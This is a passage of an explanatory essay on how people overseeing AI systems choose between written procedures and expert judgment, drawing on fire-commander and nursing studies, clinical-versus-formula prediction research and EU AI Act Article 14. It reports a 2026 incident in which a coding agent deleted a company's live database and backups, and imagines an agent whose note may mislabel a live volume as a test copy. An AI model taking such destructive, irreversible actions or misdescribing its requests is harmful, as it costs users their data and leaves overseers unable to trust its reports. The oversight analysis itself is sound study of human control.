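# When People Overseeing AI Should Follow Procedures and When They Should Use Expert Judgment

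## What overseeing an AI system involves, and two ways to decide when to intervene

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. A radiologist does this when checking the output of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. So does a software engineer who has to approve certain commands before an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) can run them. A person with this job is usually called an overseer.

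Overseers often have only minutes or seconds to let an action proceed, stop it, or escalate it (pass the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority). They can follow a procedure, meaning instructions set in advance for that kind of situation, such as a checklist or a threshold above which they always stop the action. Or they can use expert judgment, deciding on the spot from their knowledge and experience. Fire services, hospitals and armies faced this choice long before anyone oversaw AI systems, and researchers who studied such work reached different conclusions. Some would trust experienced people to see what a situation calls for. Others would bind even experts to rules, because they think judgment varies too much between people and from day to day. A third view is that beginners should follow rules and gradually outgrow them.

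### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for overseeing AI, developed after a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to spot an error is useful but is not an overseer. Under the same definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a harder test to meet than having a person present.

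Overseeing an AI system involves monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting when the comparison reveals a risk. The overseer might correct an output, halt a process, flag a case for someone else or ask for the system to be retrained. An override replaces the system's output or action with a human decision.

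Gaube and colleagues join the two parts in a loop with four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. Their running example is an AI tool that reads head scans, highlights suspicious regions and gives each scan a probability of acute bleeding. While monitoring the tool's output, the radiologist sees that it has missed a bleed, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. This changes the situation, so the radiologist returns to monitoring. Doing nothing also counts as a decision, and is usually the right one.

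The same loop can run much more slowly in the same hospital. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's errors over a longer period, and a governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. This prevents future harm but cannot help the patient whose scan is being read now. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. But it adds that people can deal with exceptional situations only if they have enough time to react and an interface that helps them do so.

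Time is one of several things an overseer can lack. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, whose analysis the 2026 framework builds on, argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation and of the available remedies
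- self-control, command over one's own attention and actions
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk

An overseer whose stop button is broken lacks causal power. An overseer watching a fleet of self-driving cars can lose self-control if the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An overseer can be ignorant of a good deal and still know enough to avert the harm.

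Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that policies, guidelines or standards determine in advance from interventions that the overseer works out just in time, using professional expertise. They do not rank the two. Their definition allows professional judgment, established criteria and legal provisions as grounds for intervening, and their template for organisations has a space for recording whether overseers decide by predefined rules or by human judgment. They do suggest giving overseers clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene, which mildly favours written guidance.

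### Misses and false alarms

With either way of deciding, an overseer can let a harmful action through (a miss) or stop or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. The overseer gathers cues, such as an output that breaks a known rule of the field or a low confidence score, until the evidence seems strong enough to act on.

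Suppose a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, submits 1,000 commands for approval in a month, 10 of which would do damage. The table uses invented figures to show how the two mistakes trade off.

| How the overseer decides | Misses (of 10 harmful commands) | False alarms (of 990 harmless commands) | Commands stopped in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only when nearly sure of harm | 4 | 10 | 16 |
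| Stops at the first doubt | 1 | 99 | 108 |
| Stops at the first doubt, with better information | 1 | 20 | 29 |

An overseer who stops commands at the first doubt catches three more harmful ones than an overseer who waits until nearly sure, but also holds up 89 more harmless ones. Stopping early is worthwhile if a miss does more than about thirty times as much harm as a false alarm (89 divided by 3), which is very likely when a customer database is at stake and very unlikely when the command changes the colour of a button. Harmful commands are also rare here, so the cautious overseer is wrong in 99 of 108 stops, and people who get that result day after day may start approving commands without looking.

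Changing how cautious an overseer is makes one kind of mistake less common but the other more common. To reduce both, the overseer has to get better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the relevant cues reach the overseer in time, and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

A written threshold mainly fixes the level of caution for everyone on every shift. The usual argument for expert judgment is instead that experienced people distinguish harmful from harmless better than a written rule can. That is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on whether their work has let them learn which cues to trust. If it does hold, their results should be closer to the bottom row of the table. A procedure can also reach the bottom row if it directs the overseer to check the right thing.

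### Ninety seconds at a database

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses, and all its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model inside the code editor Cursor. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task and reports a thirty-hour outage.

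Jer Crane of PocketOS gave more weight to the systems around the model than to the model's own decisions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway, the platform that hosted the data, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single call erase both with no confirmation step. The access tokens had such broad permissions that the agent could reach from one environment into another. Nobody had a decision to make at the moment of deletion, so it would be odd to call this a failure of somebody's judgment or rule-following.

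Now imagine a similar company with an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. In the middle of the night, the disk under the live booking database is filling up, and a coding agent assigned to free space requests approval to delete a storage volume. The agent's note describes the volume as a leftover copy from testing, and its name does look like a test volume's. But the command will run with credentials for the live system. The on-call engineer has about ninety seconds before the disk is full and the site stops taking bookings.

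If the engineer allows the command and the note is wrong, that is a miss, and the company may face something like PocketOS's thirty hours. If the engineer refuses and the note is right, that is a false alarm, and customers cannot book until someone frees the space another way. The engineer could in principle escalate to the colleague who looks after the database, but ninety seconds is little time to wake someone. Under the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the engineer has the causal power and presumably the right intentions, but is weakest on knowledge.

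### Three kinds of procedure

The company could have written different kinds of procedures beforehand to help, so "follow the procedure" can mean quite different things. In 1998 the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted safety rules into three kinds, according to how much each leaves the person following it to decide. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, explains this classification with examples from ordinary workplaces, and the classification applies fairly easily to the database.

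An action rule states what people must do, such as wear an approved hard hat on a building site. An equivalent rule at the approval gate would be to refuse every command that deletes data on the live system.

A process rule specifies how to reach a decision without fixing the result. Hale and colleagues give the example of assessing the risks before starting any new task and then controlling those found. Under such a rule, the engineer might have to confirm which system the volume belongs to, and that a backup exists somewhere else, before allowing a deletion. If either check failed, the engineer would refuse the deletion and call the database's owner.

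A goal rule specifies only the outcome. One example is "drive safely." A more measurable one is a limit on the tons of mercury a factory may release in a year. For the database, a goal rule could be that customers' bookings must always remain recoverable.

The action rule lets the engineer answer in a few seconds, but the answer will be a false alarm if the volume really is a leftover copy. The rule also needs some interpretation, because the engineer must decide whether a test copy counts as data "on the live system" when the command uses live credentials. Hale and colleagues find the same looseness in the hard-hat rule, where someone still has to decide who approves the hats and whether the site office is part of the site. The process rule would have exposed the fault at PocketOS, where the backups shared a volume with the data, but it helps only if the engineer can finish both checks in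 ninety seconds. The goal rule sets out what matters most but contains nothing about this particular volume, so the engineer must use judgment for almost everything else.

Procedure and judgment are therefore better thought of as two ends of a range than as separate options. Hale and colleagues observe that the more freedom a rule leaves, the more skill a person needs to turn it into the right action. Many real instructions fall between the two ends. For example, "Escalate if you are unsure" is a procedure, but overseers must use their own judgment to decide when it applies.

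Hale and colleagues also point out that somebody always ends up formulating an action rule. If the organisation has not supplied one, the people facing the risk must make one up at that moment. The question is then who takes the last step in formulating the rule, and when. The engineer can see this volume, which the author of a written rule could not, but has a minute and a half to think rather than weeks.

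Several pressures push organisations towards action rules or away from them. Short decision times push strongly towards them, which is why emergency instructions tend to take that form. So does the need for many people to predict each other's behaviour. Turning a goal into an action also takes time, motivation, competence and authority, and the engineer at the gate is short of time at least. But a rulebook made up of action rules has to be longer to cover the same ground, and it runs into more exceptions, including some where obeying the rule is dangerous. Hale and colleagues propose these as postulates, based on earlier work on safety rules, mostly in workplaces. They seem plausible for people overseeing AI, but they are not findings about them.

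How an organisation treats its rules matters as well as how it words them. Hale and Borys's *Working to rule, or working safely?* contrasts two views in workplace safety research. In the first, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits imposed from above, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and the people doing the work, as experts, develop them to fit the situation. If two companies had the same rule about deletions in their manuals, an engineer who allowed the command anyway, for a good reason, might be disciplined at one and asked to help rewrite the rule at the other.

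### What European law asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, deals with human oversight in Article 14. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their design must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers, the companies that place the systems on the market, must deliver them in a way that enables the assigned overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

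- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without checking it enough
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

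In Hale and Swuste's terms, this is mostly a goal rule. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article does not specify when an overseer should press the button. It comes close to an action rule only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

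As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A coding agent at a booking company would probably fall outside both groups, so the engineer would have to rely on experience and whatever procedures the company has chosen to write.

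## The case for expert judgment: studies of fire commanders and neonatal nurses

An engineer with ninety seconds to decide, and no procedure that fits, has to rely on experience. Gary Klein, an American research psychologist, has spent much of his career arguing that experience is a good thing to rely on. He helped found naturalistic decision making, a field whose researchers study skilled people at their real work, mostly by observing and interviewing them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Klein wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a leading sceptic about intuition, says the field took shape at a meeting of 30 researchers in 1989. The founders knew that experts can fail badly, because an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake the year before, but they still tend to start from admiration for experts.

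The argument for expert judgment is roughly that people who have done a job for many years recognise situations much as anyone recognises a friend's face, and a sensible thing to do comes to mind at the same time. They cannot put much of this knowledge into words, so a rulebook will leave it out. On this view, an organisation that makes them follow the rulebook anyway wastes what they know and makes it harder for newcomers to learn it.

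### Commanders who said they never made decisions

In 1984 the US Army Research Institute invited proposals for research on life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that the literature at the time implied nobody could decide well in less than half an hour, although people in some jobs plainly did. Klein's company chose to study fire commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire.

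Klein's first practice interview was discouraging, because he had just won funding to study decisions and the fire officer he interviewed could not remember ever making one. The officer, who had been a firefighter for 16 years and a commander for 12, said he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the officer replied, "It's not written down. You just know."

Another officer described a recent fire in a single-family house. Smoke was coming from the back, so it was probably a kitchen fire, and the officer sent a crew in through the house with a hose. This officer also said there had been no decision to make. Klein asked why the crew had not stayed outside, broken a back window and sprayed water in, which sounds safer. The officer explained that this would push the fire further into the house, whereas a crew working from inside drives it out. If another house had stood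 close enough to catch fire, an attack from outside might have been right. The officer had good reasons for choosing one option over the other, but after twenty years of experience the answer was too obvious to feel like a choice.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) give the full account of the study in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, though other researchers often cite a 1986 version. Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers who had each spent at least 12 years in firefighting, with an average of 23. They had tried riding along to fires, but big fires were too rare to justify the expense. Instead, they asked each officer to describe a challenging or unusual incident, usually from the past year. After the officer had told the whole story without interruption, the interviewers put the events on a timeline. They then went back over each point where the officer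 could have acted differently, asking what the officer had seen and known and what else had come to mind.

The interviews produced 32 incident accounts (29 of fires, two of rescues and one of a gas leak) and 156 decision points. A decision point was a moment when at least two courses of action were open, even if the officer had noticed only one. Officers often could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested one themselves.

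| How the officer chose | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually goes with it | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Consciously compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Klein and colleagues had expected commanders under pressure to narrow their options to two and compare them. They had thought this idea was radical, but commanders compared options even less than it predicted. Officers who did compare options usually decided based on a single consideration. For example, one officer who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away chose a hand ladder over what remained of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

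The pumping-station fire has its own column because it was so unlike the rest. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter and made a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The chiefs of six small-town fire companies had never seen anything like it, and they argued over options for days and took little action. The fire lasted a week, and the chiefs succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires that size and saw at once what to do. The officers' long service therefore helped mainly with the kinds of fire they had met before.

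Officers estimated that they made about 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute. That covers only the time spent choosing, not the time spent working out what kind of fire it was, which Klein and colleagues came to see as often the most important part.

### The recognition-primed decision model

From these interviews they built the recognition-primed decision model, an account of how experienced people choose without comparing. It can be followed through the kitchen fire:

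1. The commander takes in cues, such as the smoke at the back of a single-family house, and recognises a familiar type of situation. Knowing the type also tells the commander which further cues to watch and which to ignore.
2. Recognition brings expectations. A kitchen fire should go out soon after water reaches it.
3. It also brings a suitable goal. Here the goal is to put the fire out, but at another fire it might be to search for people or to save the building next door.
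4. A typical action comes to mind, in this case a hose crew sent through the house.
5. If there is time, the commander runs the action through in imagination, which Klein calls mental simulation. If nothing goes wrong, the commander gives the order. If there is a small problem, the commander adjusts the plan. If the problem is serious, the commander drops the plan and tries the next most typical action in the same way.

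The commander judges each option by whether it would work here, without comparing it to the others. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already described people as settling for the first option that is good enough, and called this satisficing. His description didn't explain how people find such an option without first listing many bad ones. Klein and colleagues argue that experience brings a plausible option to mind first. Similarly, strong chess players usually see a promising move at once and then explore where it leads. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

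Working this way also gives the commander an action to order at any moment. If the roof starts to give way, a commander who is halfway through imagining one option can at least order that, whereas someone halfway through scoring five options on four criteria has not yet chosen one.

These patterns are hard to turn into rules that novices can use. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions in which an officer had applied a simple "if this, then that" rule, and found none that a complete novice could have applied safely. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a good rule, but it is hard to tell when a roof is about to collapse. Officers judged this partly by how spongy the roof felt underfoot, and every roof feels spongy to inexperienced firefighters. The action rules described earlier also depend on someone recognizing when they apply.

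### The harness rescue

Klein's favourite illustration of mental simulation is a rescue from the winter of 1985. A woman had dropped from a highway overpass onto the metal bars that held up a road sign, and she lay across them face down and half conscious. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs, and the lieutenant in charge had to find a way to secure her before she slid off.

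The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front. The lieutenant imagined the crew turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger all three of them. The lieutenant then imagined attaching it from behind, but rejected that too because lifting her that way would strain her back. Tests the next day confirmed this. The lieutenant next considered a Howd strap, another standard device, but it also attaches from the front, and the lieutenant couldn't think of an unusual way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew.

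Then the lieutenant thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to the top of a ladder. It has one buckle, and the crew could fasten it from behind and tie a rope to it. The lieutenant imagined the rescue working this way and called for the belt, less than a minute after the squad had arrived. The lieutenant had considered and rejected several options one at a time, without ever asking which was best.

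But ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender and lightly dressed. Even at its tightest setting the belt was too big, and she slid through it. The crew of a ladder truck on the highway below caught her. That was partly luck, although the lieutenant had sent the truck there in case somebody fell.

According to Klein and colleagues, simply tying a rope around her wrists would have worked. The lieutenant never thought of it, because firefighters had stopped regarding rope as a main rescue tool. A careful comparison of the options the lieutenant did consider would not have helped, because all of them were flawed. The lieutenant had probably never put a ladder belt on a person of that build, and so could not imagine what would happen. Mental simulation draws on the same experience that produces the first idea, so it is a weak check when that experience is lacking.

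### When the first reading is wrong

People who recognise situations quickly will sometimes get them wrong. The expectations in the model's second step guard against this. If the commander has read the situation correctly, certain things should happen next, and if they don't, the reading is probably wrong.

One captain led a crew into a house and sprayed water on flames at the back of the ground floor. The water should have cooled the room, but the room stayed very hot, and it was oddly quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on and ordered everyone out. Shortly afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues' plainer explanation is that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and this time they did not. In *Sources of Power*, a later book, Klein suggests that such warnings may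 be hard to explain because the expert notices a departure from a pattern, which is harder to point to than something that is present.

Some expectations are more exact. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed the hoses at the source of the smoke, knowing that the smoke would turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the main fire was there. It stayed dark, so the main fire had to be further in. A firefighter on the roof then reported a soft patch, and the commander went up, felt it and ordered everybody off.

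The engineer at the approval gate could do something similar. If the volume is a leftover test copy, nobody should have written data to it for weeks. A write from two minutes ago would contradict that expectation, as the hot, quiet room did in the fire, and would be a reason to refuse the deletion even before the engineer knows what the volume is.

This habit may be teachable. According to Wildfire Today, Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and R. C. Honey ran an experiment with 48 British incident commanders. One group learned to ask themselves quick questions at key moments, including what they were trying to achieve and what they expected to happen. Commanders who have just stated what they expect should be more likely to notice when something else happens.

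But this protection depends on there being something to notice. In another of the 1988 incidents, a battalion chief and a more senior officer went up to the second floor of a converted mansion to supervise the end of the firefighting. They had looked into the attic, found no flames and were 95 per cent sure the fire was out. Nothing they could see contradicted this until they were nearly trapped. The fire had been spreading down inside a wall, and it came up the only staircase behind them. Everyone escaped through the windows, but the house could not be saved.

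### Nurses who recognised infection early

Nurses in neonatal intensive care look after premature and very sick newborns, in whom the early signs of a serious infection are slight. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 22 of these nurses, who had an average of 13 years' experience. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the nurses could detect infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive.

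At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. The researchers therefore asked what each nurse had noticed about particular babies and when, much as with the fire commanders. The nurses described a range of cues and patterns, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet covered. In a few cases the sign was the reverse of what an infected adult would show, so a nurse who carefully applied the textbook signs for adults would have misinterpreted them.

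Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital. They then turned the cues into a training programme to help new nurses spot the early signs of sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. Hospitals widely adopted the programme.

The study of neonatal nurses is probably the best evidence for Klein's side, because the nurses' judgments can be compared with a blood test. The interviewers also got the nurses to describe much of what they knew, and then taught it. This bears on a general worry about intuition, that an organisation cannot inspect or pass on knowledge that experts cannot put into words.

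Miletello's follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), gives a reason to think the nurses knew more than a list of signs. A hospital could print such a list as a checklist, and would then have needed the nurses' judgment only once, to write the procedure. The study dealt with necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Each of its early signs is likely to appear at some point in any infant's stay on the unit, so a nurse who raised the alarm at every sign would constantly give false alarms. Experienced nurses follow the signs over hours or days and notice when several begin to cluster. Miletello found that the teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn this.

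Later efforts to improve sepsis recognition have used both training in judgment and written procedures. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, used the same kind of interview to design simulation training to help nursing students recognise sepsis in adults. Perkins, Brandon and Kahn (2022), in *Development of a Novel Assessment Tool and Code Sepsis Checklist*, describe a neonatal unit that introduced a written assessment tool and a checklist because staff were detecting late-onset sepsis too slowly. Evidently, the unit could not rely on all its staff to have the skill that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter had found in 22 experienced nurses thirty years earlier.

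### How procedures can get in the way of expertise

Klein objects to procedures partly because they need expertise to work. Someone has to judge when a step is finished, whether it is having the intended effect, and whether the procedure suits the case. In JPT's *Better Decisions*, an article for petroleum engineers, Klein tells of a worker at an oil installation who radioed the control room to say that a pump sounded as if it was "pumping marbles". The control-room operator knew this meant gas was forming at the pump's inlet, which usually happens when the liquid level in the vessel feeding it has dropped too low. But two electronic sensors and a gauge showed a normal level. The operator decided the instruments must be wrong and raised the level, and the noise stopped. A closed valve had cut off the gauge and one of the sensors, and the other sensor had failed.

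A procedure of trusting the level reading when several instruments agreed would have seemed very reasonable, but following it would have left the pump running nearly dry. The case is relevant to anyone who oversees a machine through its own displays. But it is a single success that Klein chose. Operators presumably also distrust instruments that are working properly at times, and those cases are less likely to appear in an article about expertise.

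Klein also argues that organisations that tell people simply to follow the steps and fear mistakes "stamp out" the development of expertise. *Streetlights and shadows* (Klein, 2009) makes this argument at book length, and JoHo's study guide to it, *What does claim 1 entail?*, lays out the stages. People who are comfortable with a procedure stop trying to get better at the job. Supervisors grade them on compliance, so adapting becomes risky. Managers find they can hire less experienced staff and give them the manual. Eventually the procedure leads in the wrong direction and nobody notices. Manuals also go out of date. When Greg Jamieson and Chris Miller studied four North American petrochemical refineries in 2000, they found none where workers fully trusted the written procedures.

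Klein can cite training studies in which procedures helped people with typical tasks, but people who had learned how the system worked did better when something new came up. These results support teaching overseers how a system works as well as which steps to take. They give weaker support to the larger claim that adding rules makes an organisation's experienced people perform worse, because the studies compared ways of teaching and did not follow experts who had rules imposed on them.

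Klein wants to keep procedures, and would not want to fly with pilots who had forgotten their checklists. The study guide includes a five-step checklist that Peter Pronovost introduced for inserting lines into patients in intensive care, which starts with handwashing. Line infections fell to zero for the following year. Klein accepts that procedures help novices get started, guard against memory lapses and interruptions, leave more attention for the difficult parts of a task, and let team members predict each other's actions. They are also useful where staff leave so often that few become skilled. They work best where conditions vary little from case to case.

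The second-to-last of these concessions is hard to reconcile with one of Klein's examples. Child protection workers have to decide whether to leave a child with parents who may be abusive. Klein worries that checklists will displace a caseworker's sense that a home is dangerous, but also says that these workers are badly paid, leave quickly and do not develop expertise. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should give their impressions much weight over a checklist. Klein's case depends on having experts, so an organisation that relies on it should first be able to identify them.

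### Memory, reputation and results

Almost all the evidence from the fire commanders and nurses came from their memories of events. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often unaware of what influenced their behaviour, even when they readily explain it. A commander might also have briefly weighed a second option and forgotten it. The captain whose floor collapsed was describing a fire from ten years earlier. Stories also change with retelling. In Klein's 2011 version of the harness rescue, two firefighters climb out to the woman against an explicit order, but no such order appears in the 1988 account.

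Klein and colleagues anticipated much of this. They asked officers what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking when they acted, instead of simply asking why they did something, as Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments were often criticized for doing. They also probed first for rules and deliberate comparisons and turned to other explanations only when they found none, so any pressure from the interviewers worked against their finding. And they had picked difficult incidents, in which officers should have deliberated more than usual. These precautions are a good answer to the suspicion that the interviewers planted the finding, but they do less to rule out that officers considered other options and dismissed them too quickly to remember.

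Each incident took three to seven hours to code, and the team did not formally test whether two people would sort the same decision point in the same way. The 81 per cent is therefore best read as "most" rather than as a precise figure. Klein and colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. The model has held up fairly well since. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations, and that others have tested the model in laboratories.

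Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. Fire officers don't have ratings as chess players do, so researchers in this field usually rely on colleagues' opinions. If people in a department say that a fire would have spread less had a certain captain been there, that captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein defend this method, provided that the colleagues agree and their opinion reflects real results, even unmeasured ones. It seems better than going by years of service, since it can distinguish an excellent officer from a mediocre one who has served as long. But confidence or rank may also sway colleagues. The research plan for a grant connected with the nurse study, listed on Grantome, is similarly circular, because experienced and novice nurses would judge whether a profile of nurses' decision-making was valid.

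Assessments of expert judgment also depend on the standard of comparison. Naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the best people in their field. Sceptics prefer to compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the same information, and a professional can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. In a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), the field's founding collection, Jens Rasmussen replies that laboratory standards can also mislead. Researchers in the 1960s had called US Navy electronics technicians unsystematic because they took readings they could have deduced from earlier ones. Rasmussen found that expert repairers had several strategies and chose between them sensibly. An extra reading usually takes only a few seconds, and customers want the equipment working again soon. When a reading risked shutting down a live system, the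 experts took fewer.

That is a fair defence of the technicians, because speed of repair can be measured. There is no such measure for the fire commanders. Klein and colleagues say they studied how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, which is understandable because a fire cannot be rerun with a different commander. They also came across errors of judgment. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced people decide by recognition, but only indirect evidence that they decide better than they would by following a rule.

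The nurse interviews come closer to a real test, but they were about babies who turned out to be infected, so they include only the nurses' correct suspicions. They cannot show how often the same nurses felt the same alarm about a healthy baby, which may have been often because the individual signs are common. A hospital could find out by having nurses write down every suspicion before the blood result arrives. A software company could do much the same at an approval gate by having engineers write down what they expect to find before anyone checks what the volume contains.

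## The case for fixed rules: consistency, and what happens when people override algorithms

Sceptics about expert judgment have long tested it in a way the fire studies could not, by checking experts' predictions against outcomes. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted such things as academic success and violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

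*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the two ways of reaching a prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure turns the facts into a prediction. The person applying it has almost nothing to decide, much like someone following what Hale and Swuste call an action rule.

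Meehl thought clinicians predicted less accurately than statistical formulas partly because they ignored base rates, meaning how common an outcome is. An overseer makes this mistake by assuming that a suspicious-looking command is probably harmful when very few commands are. Meehl later said he avoided clinical case conferences partly because his colleagues neglected elementary statistics.

In 1955, Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his forecasts were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them. He called this the illusion of validity. It is a good reason for an organisation to judge overseers by their records and give little weight to how confident they sound.

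### 136 comparisons

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared clinical with mechanical prediction, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein give the totals:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinicians more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The formulas won by a wide margin on tasks as different as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and college grades.

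Almost half the studies were ties, so while a formula did at least as well as the clinicians in 94 per cent of the studies, the clinicians did at least as well as the formula in 54 per cent. A tie favours neither method on accuracy alone. But a formula costs very little to run, so an organisation with thousands of cases to decide has good reason to use one when accuracy is equal and save its experts' time.

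Grove's team included only forecasts about people, which ruled out weather forecasts. That may matter for AI oversight, because weather forecasters are unusually good. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. Predicting whether a command will delete the wrong volume means predicting what a machine will do, which may be more like forecasting rain than juvenile delinquency.

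A simple formula can predict better than expert judgment. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a university department's attempts to pick good students. The admissions committee's opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings the faculty later gave the students (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation at all). An equally weighted sum of each applicant's test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48. Equal weights also did better than weights calculated from half the students and tested on the rest. The committee's result is poor for a group of professors who had read the files, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since only admitted students got faculty ratings and the committee had already turned away the applicants it liked least.

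### A formula copied from the expert

Choosing weights for a formula usually takes data on how earlier cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, suggested that without such data, the formula could be built from the expert's own judgments. One example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges each caller's risk over the telephone and only occasionally learns what happened to a caller.

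To test this, Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated the patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on those scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using any patient's actual diagnosis. The resulting formula copied how that psychologist usually weighed the evidence. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' ratings with the diagnoses.

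The copies of 25 of the 29 psychologists were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. This was also true in most cases when Goldberg built the copy from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the other nine tenths. The copies had no information that the psychologists lacked. Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired, ill or distracted, and then give different answers to the same profile. The copy weighs the evidence the way the psychologist does, but applies those weights identically every time.

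The improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy reached 0.31. In one of the seven groups of patients, the psychologists clearly did better than their copies. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, but it requires 29 people to look at every case. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

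A formula copied from experts also repeats the mistakes they share, as Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in a passage Goldberg quotes. If every engineer at the booking company puts too much trust in the word "test" in a volume's name, a formula copied from them will give that word too much weight every time.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the psychology of judgment. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person's judgments and the true outcomes both depend on the same set of visible cues, though perhaps in different ways. The equation splits the person's accuracy into parts:

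accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

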